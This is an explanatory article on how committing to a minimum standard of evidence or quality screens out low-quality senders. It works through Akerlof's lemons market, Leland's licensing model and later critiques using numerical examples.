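# Committing to a minimum standard of evidence: how a receiver can screen out low-quality senders

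## How refusing weak evidence can keep low-quality senders away

Under a minimum standard of evidence, a decision-maker announces in advance that it will reject everyone whose evidence falls below a fixed strength. Drug regulators apply such rules to trial results, journal editors to statistical findings, and employers to test scores. The person seeking approval usually knows more than the decision-maker about the quality of the drug, paper or worker.

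Economists took up the general problem in the 1970s, when George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market and Hayne Leland developed a theory of licensing. Demanding strong evidence helps avoid mistakes about the cases at hand, and it also changes which cases arrive. A company with a worthless drug may never pay for a trial that it expects to fail, and the regulator can gain more from keeping such companies away than it loses by rejecting some good drugs.

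Papers in this field also call the *receiver* the principal, regulator, or manager, and the *sender* the agent, proponent, or candidate. The sender wants acceptance and supplies evidence, which the receiver uses to decide. The sender's *type* is its quality, good or bad in the simplest case. The sender often knows its type, but the receiver cannot see it.

### Why the receiver ends up with a pass mark

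Evidence is strong to the extent that good senders produce it more often than bad ones do. Its *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the sender is good than if the sender is bad. A ratio of 1 carries no information. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a belief with one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Odds" here means the probability that the sender is good divided by the probability that it is bad. If good and bad senders are equally common, the prior odds are 1, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3, which means a 75% chance that the sender is good.

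Suppose that accepting a good sender brings the receiver a gain G, accepting a bad one brings a loss L, and rejecting brings nothing. Accepting is then better than rejecting on average when the posterior odds that the sender is good exceed L/G. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, this means accepting when the likelihood ratio is at least L/G divided by the prior odds. This number is the *ex post cutoff*, the standard the receiver would choose after seeing the evidence, taking as given who applied and what they did. It rises with L and with the share of bad senders among the applicants. The prior odds are those among people who actually applied, and so depend partly on the receiver's own rule.

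Likelihood ratios are awkward to publish in a rulebook, so most receivers announce a minimum score instead. A minimum score can stand in for a minimum likelihood ratio if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, a condition statisticians call the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called one observation more favourable than another if it leads to a better opinion of the sender whatever the receiver believed beforehand. He proved that higher scores are more favourable in this sense exactly when the property holds strictly. Receivers with different prior opinions will therefore all want a minimum score and will disagree only about where to set it. Normal distributions that differ only in their mean have the property, as do the exponential and Poisson families.

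A minimum standard can fail when very high scores are more typical of bad senders than good ones. For example, good senders might score around 2 on a test, with a standard deviation of 1, while bad senders score around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because some of them cheat. If there are equal numbers of each and the stakes are equal, the receiver should accept scores between about 0.8 and 4.6 and reject a 5. A pass mark can't do this because it accepts every score above it.

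When the property holds, a pass mark is also the right kind of rule for a receiver who fixes the rule in advance. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, bases this on a 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin. For any acceptance rule, some pass mark accepts every good type at least as often and every bad type at most as often. Switching to that pass mark makes applying more attractive to good senders and less attractive to bad ones, so the receiver loses nothing with either group.

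A *standard of evidence* is the smallest likelihood ratio, or the equivalent pass mark, at which the receiver accepts. *Commitment* is the receiver's ability to set that standard before senders act and to apply it even when the receiver would later prefer not to. A standard is *harsh* if it is above the ex post cutoff and *lenient* if it is below. In *Testing under Information Manipulation*, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun describe a manager who hires based on a test. A harsh manager rejects some marginal candidates whom it would be better to hire on the evidence, and a lenient (or "soft") manager hires some whom it would be better to reject.

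### Two types of sender and one test

Why would anyone choose in advance to make decisions that look wrong when the time comes? A small example shows the whole mechanism.

Suppose half the senders are good. The receiver gains 1 from accepting a good sender, loses 1 from accepting a bad one and gets 0 from rejecting. Any sender, good or bad, loses 0.10 by applying and gains 1 if accepted. Each applicant takes a test whose scores are normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 2 for good senders and 0 for bad ones. The likelihood ratio of good to bad at score z is therefore exp(2z − 2), which is 1 at a score of 1, about 2.7 at 1.5 and about 7.4 at 2.

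If a receiver makes no promises and both types apply, the prior odds are 1 and the stakes are equal, so the ex post cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 1, or a score of z = 1. Good senders pass 84.1% of the time and bad ones 15.9%. Bad senders do apply, because paying 0.10 for a 15.9% chance at a prize of 1 gives them an average profit of about 0.059. The receiver's expected payoff per sender in the population is 0.5 × 0.841 − 0.5 × 0.159 = 0.341.

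Now suppose the receiver commits to a pass mark just above 1.28, where the likelihood ratio is about 1.76. A bad sender's chance of passing drops just below 10%. Bad senders would then lose on average by applying, so they stay away. Good senders pass 76.4% of the time, and applying is still well worth it for them. The receiver's expected payoff is half of 0.764, or 0.382.

The receiver does better at the higher mark only because the bad senders stop applying. If they had kept applying at the mark of 1.28, the receiver would have got only 0.332, which is less than at the mark of 1. The higher mark is therefore a worse way to sort a fixed pool of applications.

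Part of this comes at the expense of good senders, whose expected profit falls from 0.741 to 0.664 because more of them fail. If the receiver were a public body that counted senders' profits equally with its own gains, it would prefer the mark of 1, because the total is 0.741 per sender there and 0.714 at the higher mark. Whether a harsh standard is a good idea can therefore depend on whose gains count, even when it plainly works.

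### The receiver's temptation

Once the policy keeps bad senders away, the receiver no longer has a reason to reject applicants who fall short of the pass mark. Every applicant is now good, so the receiver knows that the 23.6% who fall short are good senders who scored low by chance. Accepting any one of them would bring a gain of 1. With no bad senders in the pool, the prior odds are infinite and there is no ex post cutoff, because even a score of −3 comes from a good sender. A receiver free to reconsider would therefore accept every applicant.

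Senders can also foresee that the receiver may relent. If bad senders expect this, they apply, and the receiver again has reason to reject low scores. At an application cost of 0.10, this restores the original equilibrium, in which both types apply, the pass mark is 1 and the receiver's expected gain is 0.341. The promise would add 0.041 to that gain, but only if senders believed it, which requires a statute, a reputation or some other device that penalizes the receiver for breaking it.

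A higher application cost does not solve the problem. If applying costs 0.20, a bad sender would lose money by applying at a pass mark of 1, but the receiver still cannot keep all bad senders out without commitment. If they all stayed away, the receiver would accept everybody, and they would come back. In equilibrium, about 73% of bad senders apply and the ex post cutoff is 0.84, the pass mark at which a bad applicant breaks even. The receiver then expects 0.366. A receiver who can commit sets its mark just above 0.84, keeps every bad sender out and expects 0.438. The two pass marks are almost identical, and the receivers differ only in that nobody expects the second one to adjust its mark.

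Commitment is valuable when somebody else acts on a forecast of the decision. The receiver in the example doesn't need it to guard against weakness of will, because the receiver's preferences never change. *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (2022), a study of researchers who register their statistical methods before seeing data, notes that a rational decision-maker with consistent preferences, acting alone, has no use for a commitment device. Such a person loses nothing by waiting for each result before deciding what to do with it.

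### When applying is nearly free

A bad sender stays away only if its chance of passing, multiplied by the prize, is less than the cost of applying. If that cost is low, the chance must be tiny, and with a noisy test the receiver can make it tiny only by also failing a great many good senders. The table changes only the cost and keeps the rest of the example fixed.

| Cost of applying (prize = 1) | Pass mark that excludes bad senders | Likelihood ratio at that mark | Good senders who pass | Receiver expects |
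|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 83.2% | 0.416 |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.76 | 76.4% | 0.382 |
| 0.064 | 1.52 | 2.8 | 68.4% | 0.342 |
| 0.05 | 1.64 | 3.6 | 63.9% | 0.319 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 14 | 37.2% | 0.186 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 65 | 13.8% | 0.069 |

The receiver gets a payoff of 0.341 by letting both types apply and using the ex post cutoff. Excluding bad senders does better only if the cost of applying exceeds about 0.064 of the prize. At a cost of 0.001, exclusion keeps out every bad sender, but the receiver also rejects six in seven good ones and gets about a fifth of the payoff it could have had by accepting some bad senders.

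Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, apply the same arithmetic to drug approval. A clinical trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it stays out. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million from the same test. With twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an 80% pass rate for the effective ones, 56% of the drugs approved in the high-profit case would be ineffective. Bates and colleagues note that cutting the false-pass rate to 0.5% would restore deterrence. Their illustration simply replaces the old test with the stricter one. On a test like the one in the table, where a single pass mark governs both kinds of error, a cut of that size would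 cause many effective drugs to fail.

The break-even figure of 0.064 applies when half the senders are good. Bad senders who stay away do no harm, so the payoff from exclusion, counted per good sender, does not depend on how many of them there are, whereas the payoff from letting everyone apply does. With nine bad senders for every good one, the same calculation puts the break-even cost at about 0.006 of the prize, a tenth of the earlier figure. Harsh standards therefore suit fields where worthless proposals are plentiful. Tetenov defends them for this reason, arguing that anybody can think up thousands of educational reforms that do nothing.

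Having only two types also makes the choice look starker than it usually is, because any pass mark either keeps out all the bad senders or attracts all of them. Tetenov lets quality vary continuously, from harmful through useless to valuable, and finds that a receiver with a definite prior belief about that range should always set its pass mark somewhat below the level that keeps out everything harmful, provided it thinks some good proposals exist. At the full-exclusion mark, the sender who is just indifferent about applying has a product of zero value. Lowering the mark slightly therefore lets in only a few barely harmful products, which does almost no harm, and raises the chance of approval for every good product. The best mark rises back towards full exclusion as the receiver comes to believe that nearly all potential proposals are bad.

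So far, the receiver has controlled only the standard of evidence. Many receivers have other tools, and some of these keep bad senders out at a lower cost. Guasch and Weiss (1982), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Wage—Productivity Gaps*, model firms that choose a hiring standard together with a wage schedule and an application fee. In the example, a fee that raised the total cost of applying from 0.001 to 0.16 would let the receiver keep bad senders out with a pass mark of 1, as long as it stuck to that mark. The receiver would then collect 0.421, not counting the fee. Fines for failing can also keep bad senders out, because they fall mostly on those senders. At a pass mark of 1, a fine of 0.19 would be enough, even if applying cost only 0.001. Nalebuff and Scharfstein (1987), in *Testing in Models of Asymmetric Information*, set out conditions under which testing completely overcomes the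 problem of hidden quality, and their analysis generalises an earlier result by James Mirrlees on unlimited fines.

A large enough required payment can replace evidence. Tetenov considers senders who know their quality exactly, profit more from approval the better their product is, and can spend as much as they like on a trial. The regulator's best policy is then to approve everyone who spends as much as approval would be worth to the sender of a product with zero value, and to ignore the trial results. Real regulators are seldom free to do this, and many good senders could not raise the money. A harsh standard of evidence matters most where fees and fines are limited but applying still costs something.

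### Screening and signalling

Hidden quality can be revealed through signalling or screening, which economists distinguish by who moves first. Stiglitz and Weiss, in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, reserve the term signalling for games in which the informed party acts first, as when a worker earns a degree and employers then decide what to pay. In screening, the uninformed party moves first and sets terms under which different types choose differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, credited Michael Spence with the theory of costly signals and Joseph Stiglitz with the idea that an uninformed party, such as an insurer, can offer a menu of contracts and learn from what people pick.

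A receiver that commits to a pass mark screens senders by giving them two options: paying the cost of the test and being judged by that mark, or not applying. The receiver can learn more from this choice than from the test result. In the example, applying reveals that the sender is good, which no finite score could prove. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) develops this into a method of inference, in which the receiver designs its approval policy so that a sender's decision to run a trial reveals something about the sender's private beliefs.

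Without the commitment, the order of moves reverses. The sender applies first, and the receiver chooses a cutoff after seeing the application and the score. Applying becomes a signal, but a poor one. Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Signalling* gives the condition that signalling costs must differ between types for the signal to be useful, and here applying costs every sender 0.10. Applying is less attractive to a bad sender only because a bad sender is less likely to pass, and that difference lasts only while the receiver keeps failing people. If an application were enough to convince the receiver, bad senders would immediately apply too.

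### Who applies, what evidence they produce, and what they show

The example isolates one effect by assuming that applicants cannot study for the test, tamper with it, or hide the result. In practice, a standard of evidence can affect any of these behaviors, and the best standard may be different for each.

The effect on *who applies* depends on senders knowing something about their own quality before they pay to apply, and on the application cost being high enough to deter those with poor prospects. This effect is a reason to set a stricter standard than the ex post cutoff, within the limits in the table.

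A standard can also change the evidence senders produce. In Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's model, both types of sender take the test, and each can put hidden effort into raising its score. Effort by good senders makes the test more informative, while effort by bad senders makes it less informative. Neither type exerts effort when the pass mark is so low that everyone passes or so high that nobody does, and effort peaks somewhere in between. A receiver who wants to discourage effort by bad senders can therefore set the pass mark either above or below that peak. Sometimes the lenient standard is the better deterrent, which the example with fixed scores does not show.

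Finally, senders choose *what to show*. A seller with several test results may publish the flattering ones and withhold the rest. Milgrom modelled a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is withheld, so the salesman ends up revealing everything. He may not reveal everything if the buyer cannot tell whether he had anything to reveal. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who decide whether to pay for a test, which test to take, and whether to disclose the result. These sellers initially know no more about their asset than buyers do, so there are no knowingly bad sellers to deter, but a higher certification standard can still leave buyers better informed and reduce the money sellers waste on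 testing.

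## 1970 to 1979: from the market for lemons to Leland's theory of licensing

A receiver loses something each time it accepts a bad sender. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described how bad sellers also do harm when buyers can't identify them. They lower the price that every seller receives, so the best sellers leave.

Akerlof's example was used cars. Someone who buys a new car doesn't know whether it is a good one or a lemon, American slang for a bad one. After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but second-hand buyers still can't tell, so good cars and lemons must sell at the same price. That price is too low for a good car, so its owner keeps it, and most of the cars on sale are lemons. Akerlof offered this as the reason a car loses so much value on leaving the showroom, a loss he wrote was usually explained by the joy of owning something new.

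The market can disappear when cars span a whole range of qualities. Suppose quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer. (Akerlof's scale ran from 0 to 2, which makes no difference.) Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold.

If all the owners offer their cars, average quality is 0.5 and buyers will pay 0.75. Owners of cars better than 0.75 withdraw them. Average quality drops to 0.375, and buyers will pay only 0.5625, which drives out the next group. The price falls by a quarter each round. At any price p, the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p and are worth 0.75p on average to a buyer, so buyers would lose a quarter of their money on average. No cars are sold, although trading all of them would have produced an average gain of 0.25 per car.

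Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the amount by which buyers are cheated and the loss of the honest business it drives out. He saw the same process in health insurance, where the customer knows more about the risk than the insurer does. Raising the premium drives away the healthiest applicants first, so even a higher premium may not cover the risk of those who remain. In a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65.

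Near the end of the paper, Akerlof lists institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not coming back. He covers licensing in one short paragraph, which mentions doctors, lawyers and barbers, then lists diplomas, doctorates and the Nobel Prize as certificates of skill. He doesn't model what a licence does to a market, but he makes two points that matter later. A certifying body has to be credible, and institutions of this kind tend to concentrate power, which can itself have bad consequences.

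### Leland's market without a standard

Leland supplied the missing model in 1979 in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*. The blog Healthcare Economist works through a simple version with physicians as the sellers.

Each physician can supply one unit of service, and quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. A physician of quality q could earn R(q) doing something else, and this opportunity cost rises with q. Patients know only the average quality of the physicians in practice. The price they will pay, p(average quality, quantity), rises with average quality and falls as the quantity on offer grows.

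At any given price, the physicians who practise are those whose alternatives pay less, which means everyone from the worst up to some quality q*. The quantity supplied is therefore q*, and average quality is q*/2. The best physician still in practice is just indifferent about staying, so in equilibrium

R(q*) = p(q*/2, q*)

Akerlof's used-car market is the special case in which R(q) = q and the price is 1.5 times average quality. The equation then becomes q* = 0.75q*, and its only solution is q* = 0.

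Leland showed that such markets generally supply too little quality, even when they don't collapse. Let W be total welfare, meaning everything buyers would be willing to pay for the service minus the sellers' opportunity costs. Let V be the extra amount that all the buyers together would pay for one more unit of average quality. If slightly better sellers than q* joined the market, welfare would change at the rate

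dW/dq = p − R(q*) + ½V

The ½ appears because average quality is half of q*. In equilibrium p equals R(q*), so the two terms cancel, leaving ½V, which is positive. The next seller to join would be better than all the sellers already in the market and would raise average quality for every buyer. But that seller stays out because they would receive only an average seller's price.

This result depends on better sellers having better alternatives. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that it can fail when opportunity costs fall as quality rises. The last seller to join is then the worst in the market and lowers the average quality.

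### What a minimum quality does

Now suppose that a licensing board can see quality and bans everyone below a level L. Sellers from L to q* remain. Quantity is q* − L, average quality is (q* + L)/2, and the equilibrium condition becomes

R(q*) = p((q* + L)/2, q* − L)

In the used-car example, where buyers compete and bid the price up to what an average car is worth to them, this gives q* = 0.75(q* + L), or q* = 3L. Cars of quality L to 3L are sold. Each sale produces a gain of half the car's quality, for a total gain of 2L². Once L reaches 1/3, the best cars are already on the market, so a higher standard can only remove cars, and the total gain is 0.25(1 − L²).

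| Minimum quality L | Qualities that trade | Price | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.080 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.125 | 0.1875 |

The best standard is 1/3, which achieves 0.222 of a possible 0.25. A minimum standard stops Akerlof's downward spiral partway. With a minimum of 0.2, the price buyers will pay still falls from 0.9 to 0.825 and then 0.769 as the best sellers withdraw, but it settles at 0.6 because the worst cars are no longer on the market to lower it further.

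Each banned car was worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, and with full information all of them would have sold. Society loses the missing 0.028 by banning them. The gain comes from the good cars that the higher price brings in. Berk and van Binsbergen (2019), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, attribute Leland's result to this entry of better sellers, which does not happen in their own model because the supply of skill is fixed.

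### Does a little licensing always help?

Accounts of Leland's paper disagree about how general his result is. According to Healthcare Economist, he showed that some licensing always improves welfare when buyers are completely uninformed. Leland himself claimed less in his abstract. He wrote that minimum standards "will increase welfare in a number of cases", though they are not generally the ideal remedy. In *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information* (1990), Chambers and Weiss also credit him only with showing that standards can improve on an unregulated market, and they argue that other policies do better.

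The model supports the cautious reading. When the board raises L slightly, welfare changes at the rate

dW/dL = ½(1 + dq*/dL)V − [p − R(L)]

The first term is the benefit of higher average quality, which rises because the worst sellers leave and better ones join at the top. The second is the loss from sales no longer made at the bottom. Buyers valued the last unit sold at p, and the seller who has just lost the right to trade could have supplied it at a cost of only R(L). Either term can be larger, including at L = 0, where licensing begins.

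Even a low minimum standard can reduce the total gain from trade. Suppose that a service of quality q costs the seller q to provide and is worth 0.3 + 0.5q to a buyer. Without a standard, sellers of quality up to 0.4 trade, and the total gain is 0.08. A minimum of 0.1 attracts better sellers, up to 0.433, but the total gain falls to 0.056. A sale at quality q produces a gain of 0.3 − 0.5q, so the lowest-quality sales, which the standard bans, produce the largest gains.

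Quality is still under-supplied in this market, because sales up to a quality of 0.6 would be worthwhile. A minimum standard is a poor remedy because it can attract higher-quality sellers only by excluding lower-quality ones. A subsidy of 0.15 per sale would bring in every seller up to 0.6 without excluding any, and would raise the total gain to its maximum of 0.09, ignoring the cost of raising the money.

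When costs and prices are linear in quality and every buyer puts the same value on extra quality, a small standard helps if buyers value an extra unit of quality at more than it costs sellers, and hurts if they value it at less. In the used-car example, buyers value an extra unit at 1.5 and it costs sellers 1. In the example where licensing hurts, buyers value it at only 0.5.

Leland also identified the kinds of market most likely to benefit from a standard. Healthcare Economist lists them as markets where buyers are sensitive to quality, where demand is inelastic (buyers cut back little when the price rises), and where extra quality is cheap to provide. The reasons are easier to see from the rate at which a higher standard brings in better sellers. Write v for what the marginal buyer would pay for one more unit of average quality, s for the fall in price caused by one more unit of supply,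 and R′ for the rate at which opportunity cost rises with quality. Then

dq*/dL = (½v + s) / (R′ − ½v + s)

When buyers are sensitive to quality, v is large, so removing the worst sellers raises the price a lot and many better ones join. V is also large, so each improvement in average quality is worth more. When higher quality adds little to a seller's costs, R′ is small, and a modest rise in price attracts many good sellers. The worst sellers then have costs close to the price, so little is lost when the board bans them.

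The case for inelastic demand is less clear-cut. Inelastic demand means a large s, which pushes dq*/dL towards 1, so roughly one better seller arrives for each one the board removes. This is an improvement when R′ is larger than v, because fewer than one would otherwise have arrived. In the used-car example, three arrive for each one removed, and less elastic demand would reduce that number.

Healthcare Economist judges that medicine probably meets the first two conditions and fails the third, since good medical care is expensive to provide.

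### When the profession sets its own standard

Leland concluded that a profession setting its own standard is likely to set it too high, because its members benefit when the price of their service rises. For society as a whole, a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers, unless it reflects better service or attracts better sellers.

If all buyers value extra quality equally, the profession's gain from a slightly higher standard exceeds society's gain by

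s × (quantity sold) × (1 − dq*/dL)

This is the part of the price rise caused by scarcity, multiplied by the number of units sold. It is positive whenever a higher standard reduces the quantity sold.

It is zero in the used-car example, where demand is flat. Because buyers compete, sellers get the whole gain from trade, so an owners' association would choose the standard that is best for society, 1/3. For an example where the two standards differ, suppose the price is 1 + 1.5 × (average quality) − (quantity), and a seller of quality q again has an opportunity cost of q.

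| Standard | Qualities that trade | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.640 |
| 1/7, best for society | 1/7 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.735 |
| 0.4, best for sellers | 0.4 to 1 | 1.45 | 0.450 | 0.180 | 0.630 |

A standard of 1/7 benefits buyers and sellers equally. Above that level, all the best sellers are already in the market, so a stricter standard attracts nobody new and only makes the service scarcer. Sellers as a group would still raise it to 0.4. Buyers would then get about half the benefit they would get at 1/7, and the combined benefit to buyers and sellers would be slightly lower than with no licensing at all. A standard that could help can therefore do harm when the profession sets it, a concrete example of Akerlof's worry about concentrated power.

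Healthcare Economist mentions that a profession may set the standard too low as well as too high. The price depends on what the least eager buyer will pay. If the other buyers care much more about quality, the profession earns little from improvements they would value highly, so it may not require them.

### Licences and certificates

A seller must have a *licence* to trade but can trade without a *certificate*. Berk and van Binsbergen treat a licence as a minimum standard and a certificate as a form of disclosure. According to Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing where it is available. His model assumes that certification and the other ways of informing buyers cost too much.

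In the used-car example, certifying every car with a quality of at least 1/3 does exactly as well as licensing at the same level. Certified cars sell at a price of 1. Sellers may still offer the other cars, but buyers know that their quality ranges from 0 to 1/3, and trade in them collapses for the reason Akerlof gave.

Certificates have an advantage over a licence when there is more than one grade. A second-class certificate for cars of quality between 1/9 and 1/3 would let those cars sell too, at a price of 1/3, and raise the total gain from 0.222 to 0.247. A licence cannot do this because it gives the buyer only one piece of information and forbids every sale below the minimum standard.

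### When the seller moves first

Two years before the licensing paper, Leland and David Pyle published *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (1977), about a market where nobody sets a standard. An entrepreneur knows what a project is worth and needs money from outside investors, who don't know. Investors can't rely on the entrepreneur's claim that the project is excellent, because any entrepreneur could say the same. But disclosure rules let them see how large a share of the company the entrepreneur keeps.

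Keeping a large share is costly because it ties up the entrepreneur's wealth in one risky project. It is more costly when the project is poor, because the entrepreneur gives up the chance to sell shares for more than they are worth. Owners of better projects therefore keep more, and investors are right to pay more for companies whose founders do so.

In Leland and Pyle's worked example, the entrepreneur keeps a fraction α of the shares, has risk aversion b, and faces a risk Z that is specific to the project. With an interest rate of zero, the schedule on which investors and entrepreneurs settle is

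value of project − cost of project = −bZ × [ln(1 − α) + α]

If b × Z is 1, keeping a quarter of the shares signals that the project is worth 0.04 more than it costs, keeping half signals 0.19, and keeping three-quarters signals 0.64. If the project's risk is unrelated to that of the wider market, an entrepreneur who keeps half the company bears a risk equivalent to losing 0.125 of the 0.19 that the project adds. Leland and Pyle prove that entrepreneurs with ordinary preferences always hold more of their own projects than they would if they could tell investors the truth and be believed.

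In return, entrepreneurs in the worked example undertake a project exactly when it is worth more than it costs, as they would if everyone had full information. A licence set at 1/3 in the used-car market forbids some worthwhile sales, whereas here the good senders carry extra risk to reveal their quality. The investors also don't need to commit to anything, because they pay what the project is worth given the share they observe and have no reason to change their minds afterwards.

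### From standards of quality to standards of evidence

Leland's licensing board observes each seller's quality directly, so it makes no mistakes about individual sellers, and the cost of applying plays no part in his model. A receiver with only noisy evidence therefore cannot use his calculation of the best minimum standard, L, to set a pass mark.

Leland's account of how a standard affects good senders does carry over, at least where the reward for being accepted depends on who else is accepted. If the reward were fixed, a stricter standard could only hurt good senders. In Leland's market, the reward rises with the average quality of those who pass, so a stricter standard can make good sellers better off and bring in some who would otherwise have stayed out. A journal with a demanding standard may attract strong papers for the same reason, if readers judge each paper partly by the quality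 of the journal's other papers.

The used-car board has the same commitment problem. Suppose it has set its minimum at 1/3 and the owner of a car of quality 0.3 asks for an exception. The car is worth 0.45 to a buyer, so the sale would produce a gain of 0.15, and one extra car would hardly change the average quality. The board should therefore grant the request if it considers only that car. But if it grants the same exception to every car between 0.3 and 1/3, the price falls from 1 to 0.9 and the best tenth of cars leave the market. The exceptions add about 0.005 to the total gain, but losing the best cars reduces it by about 0.048.

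The same argument for an exception applies to every car below the minimum, since each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. A board that decided every case on its merits would end up with no standard and no market. In the terms used for evidence, the minimum of 1/3 is a harsh standard. Leland's model avoids the problem of exceptions because the minimum is a legal requirement, and an unlicensed seller may not trade even with a willing buyer. An employer or journal editor who announces a standard of evidence usually has no such law to rely on when a promising case falls just short.

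## 1980 to 2026: objections to the licensing result and what the data show

Leland's case for a minimum standard depends on the assumption that a higher price draws good sellers into the market. Later economists changed this assumption and several others, and reached different conclusions about who gains.

### When the best sellers are already in the market

Metzger assumed in 1988 that opportunity cost falls as quality rises. This may happen if skill makes the job easier and the best sellers give up the least by doing it. Any price that attracts a bad seller then also attracts every better one, so a minimum standard cannot bring in better sellers.

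A standard can still help such a market. Suppose a service of quality q is worth q to a buyer and costs the seller 0.8 − 0.6q to provide, and that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without a standard, every seller with quality above about 0.27 sells, at a price of 0.64. That is too many sellers, because services below 0.5 cost more to provide than they are worth. A minimum of 0.5 removes exactly those sellers and raises the total gain from trade from 0.159 to 0.200, the same as under full information. The whole benefit comes from keeping low quality out, rather than from attracting high quality as in the used-car example.

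Under the same assumption, there are also markets where any effective standard does harm. If every service were worth 1 + q to a buyer, all the sellers would trade and every sale would be worthwhile, so a standard could only prevent worthwhile sales. Metzger concluded that hidden quality alone is not enough to justify licensing. He added that rules requiring education may or may not help society, even when education sorts able people from less able ones.

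### Sellers with a reputation to lose

Buyers in Leland's model learn nothing from past purchases. In Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980, final version 1983), buyers judge a firm by the quality it sold last period. A firm with a good reputation can cheat them once by selling the worst legal quality at the price of a good product and then closing down.

Let c(q) be the cost of making one unit of quality q, q₀ the lowest legal quality and r the interest rate per period. A cheat earns p(q) − c(q₀) once. An honest firm earns p(q) − c(q) now and in every later period, which is worth (1 + r)/r times as much as earning it once. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating only if the price is high enough. Competition from new firms, which must sell good products at the bottom price for one period to establish themselves, keeps it from going any higher. The price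 that satisfies both conditions is

p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

The second term is the premium for a good reputation. A higher legal minimum reduces it, because a seller who cheats must spend more on the product and so gains less by cheating. If c(q) is q² and r is 0.2, a product of quality 1 costs 1 to make and sells for 1.20 with no minimum, or 1.15 with a minimum of 0.5.

So a standard can help buyers of the best products by banning products that they would never buy. It hurts buyers who wanted something below the minimum, because they must now pay for better quality or go without. Shapiro proved that even the best minimum always hurts some buyers in this way. The case for a standard is strongest for products that people buy rarely or take a long time to judge, because infrequent purchases and slow judgment both give a cheat more time and have the same effect as a higher r.

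Established firms also lose from a minimum standard. A minimum of 0.5 reduces the value of the reputation of a firm selling quality 1 from 1.20 to 0.90. The owners of Shapiro's best firms would therefore want no minimum, unlike Leland's professionals, who want a standard that is too high.

### A club that polices itself

Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, asked when an industry would enforce a standard voluntarily. In their model each firm is the only seller on its island. Customers buy twice and discover quality only after the first purchase. Between purchases, a share m of them moves to another island, where they know nothing about the local firm.

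A firm acting alone earns a reward for quality only on second purchases by customers who stay. It therefore supplies (1 − m)/2 of the quality it would offer to fully informed customers, where m is the share of customers who move. This fraction is at most half, and it is a quarter if half the customers move.

The firms could instead form a club, promise the full-information quality and pay to inspect one another before trading starts. Members have a reason to expel a cheat, because some of the cheat's disappointed customers will move to their islands and distrust the whole club. But each member meets only a small share of these customers. Members will expel a cheat only if m(1 + m) exceeds a number proportional to the number of firms times the cost of inspecting one, so a large club whose customers seldom move will not police itself.

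Gehrig and Jost give the example of an association that Swiss regional banks founded in 1971 without a supervisory board. The association appointed examiners only after a regional bank in Thun failed in 1991, damaging the members' reputation.

The club in the model chooses a sensible standard, unlike Leland's profession, because its members don't compete with one another and so none profits from keeping rivals out. A regulator who knows as much as the members could impose the same standard by law. Gehrig and Jost find that self-regulation does better only if the regulator is unsure of the firms' costs and puts enough weight on their profits.

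### Removing charlatans also removes competitors

Berk and van Binsbergen argue that consumers can lose even when a standard works as its supporters intend. In their model, a small, fixed number of people have a valuable skill. Anyone else can pose as a professional, and these charlatans provide nothing. Each provider has a public signal, such as an exam grade, that tends to be higher for skilled people. Buyers choose among providers by signal and price.

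These buyers know how likely a provider is to be a charlatan, and they pay less when the chance is high. If a standard removes some charlatans, the average service improves, but its price rises by the same amount, so buyers are no better off. The standard also leaves fewer providers competing for customers, which raises the price further.

Suppose there is one skilled person for every ten unskilled ones, and everybody values the skill at 1. Suppose also that signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for skilled people and 0 for unskilled people. The provider with the lowest signal still in business has only a 1.6% chance of being skilled and works for nothing. Competition from this provider forces the others to leave every buyer an expected gain of 0.016. Across all buyers, these gains total about a sixth of the value that skilled providers create. If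 the government published a perfect list of charlatans, buyers would bid the price of a skilled provider up to 1 and gain nothing.

Berk and van Binsbergen prove that better information always lowers consumers' total gain if the skill is scarce enough. Licensing does further harm because it also shuts out skilled people who happen to get a bad grade. Licensing lowers the combined gain of buyers and sellers, while better information raises it.

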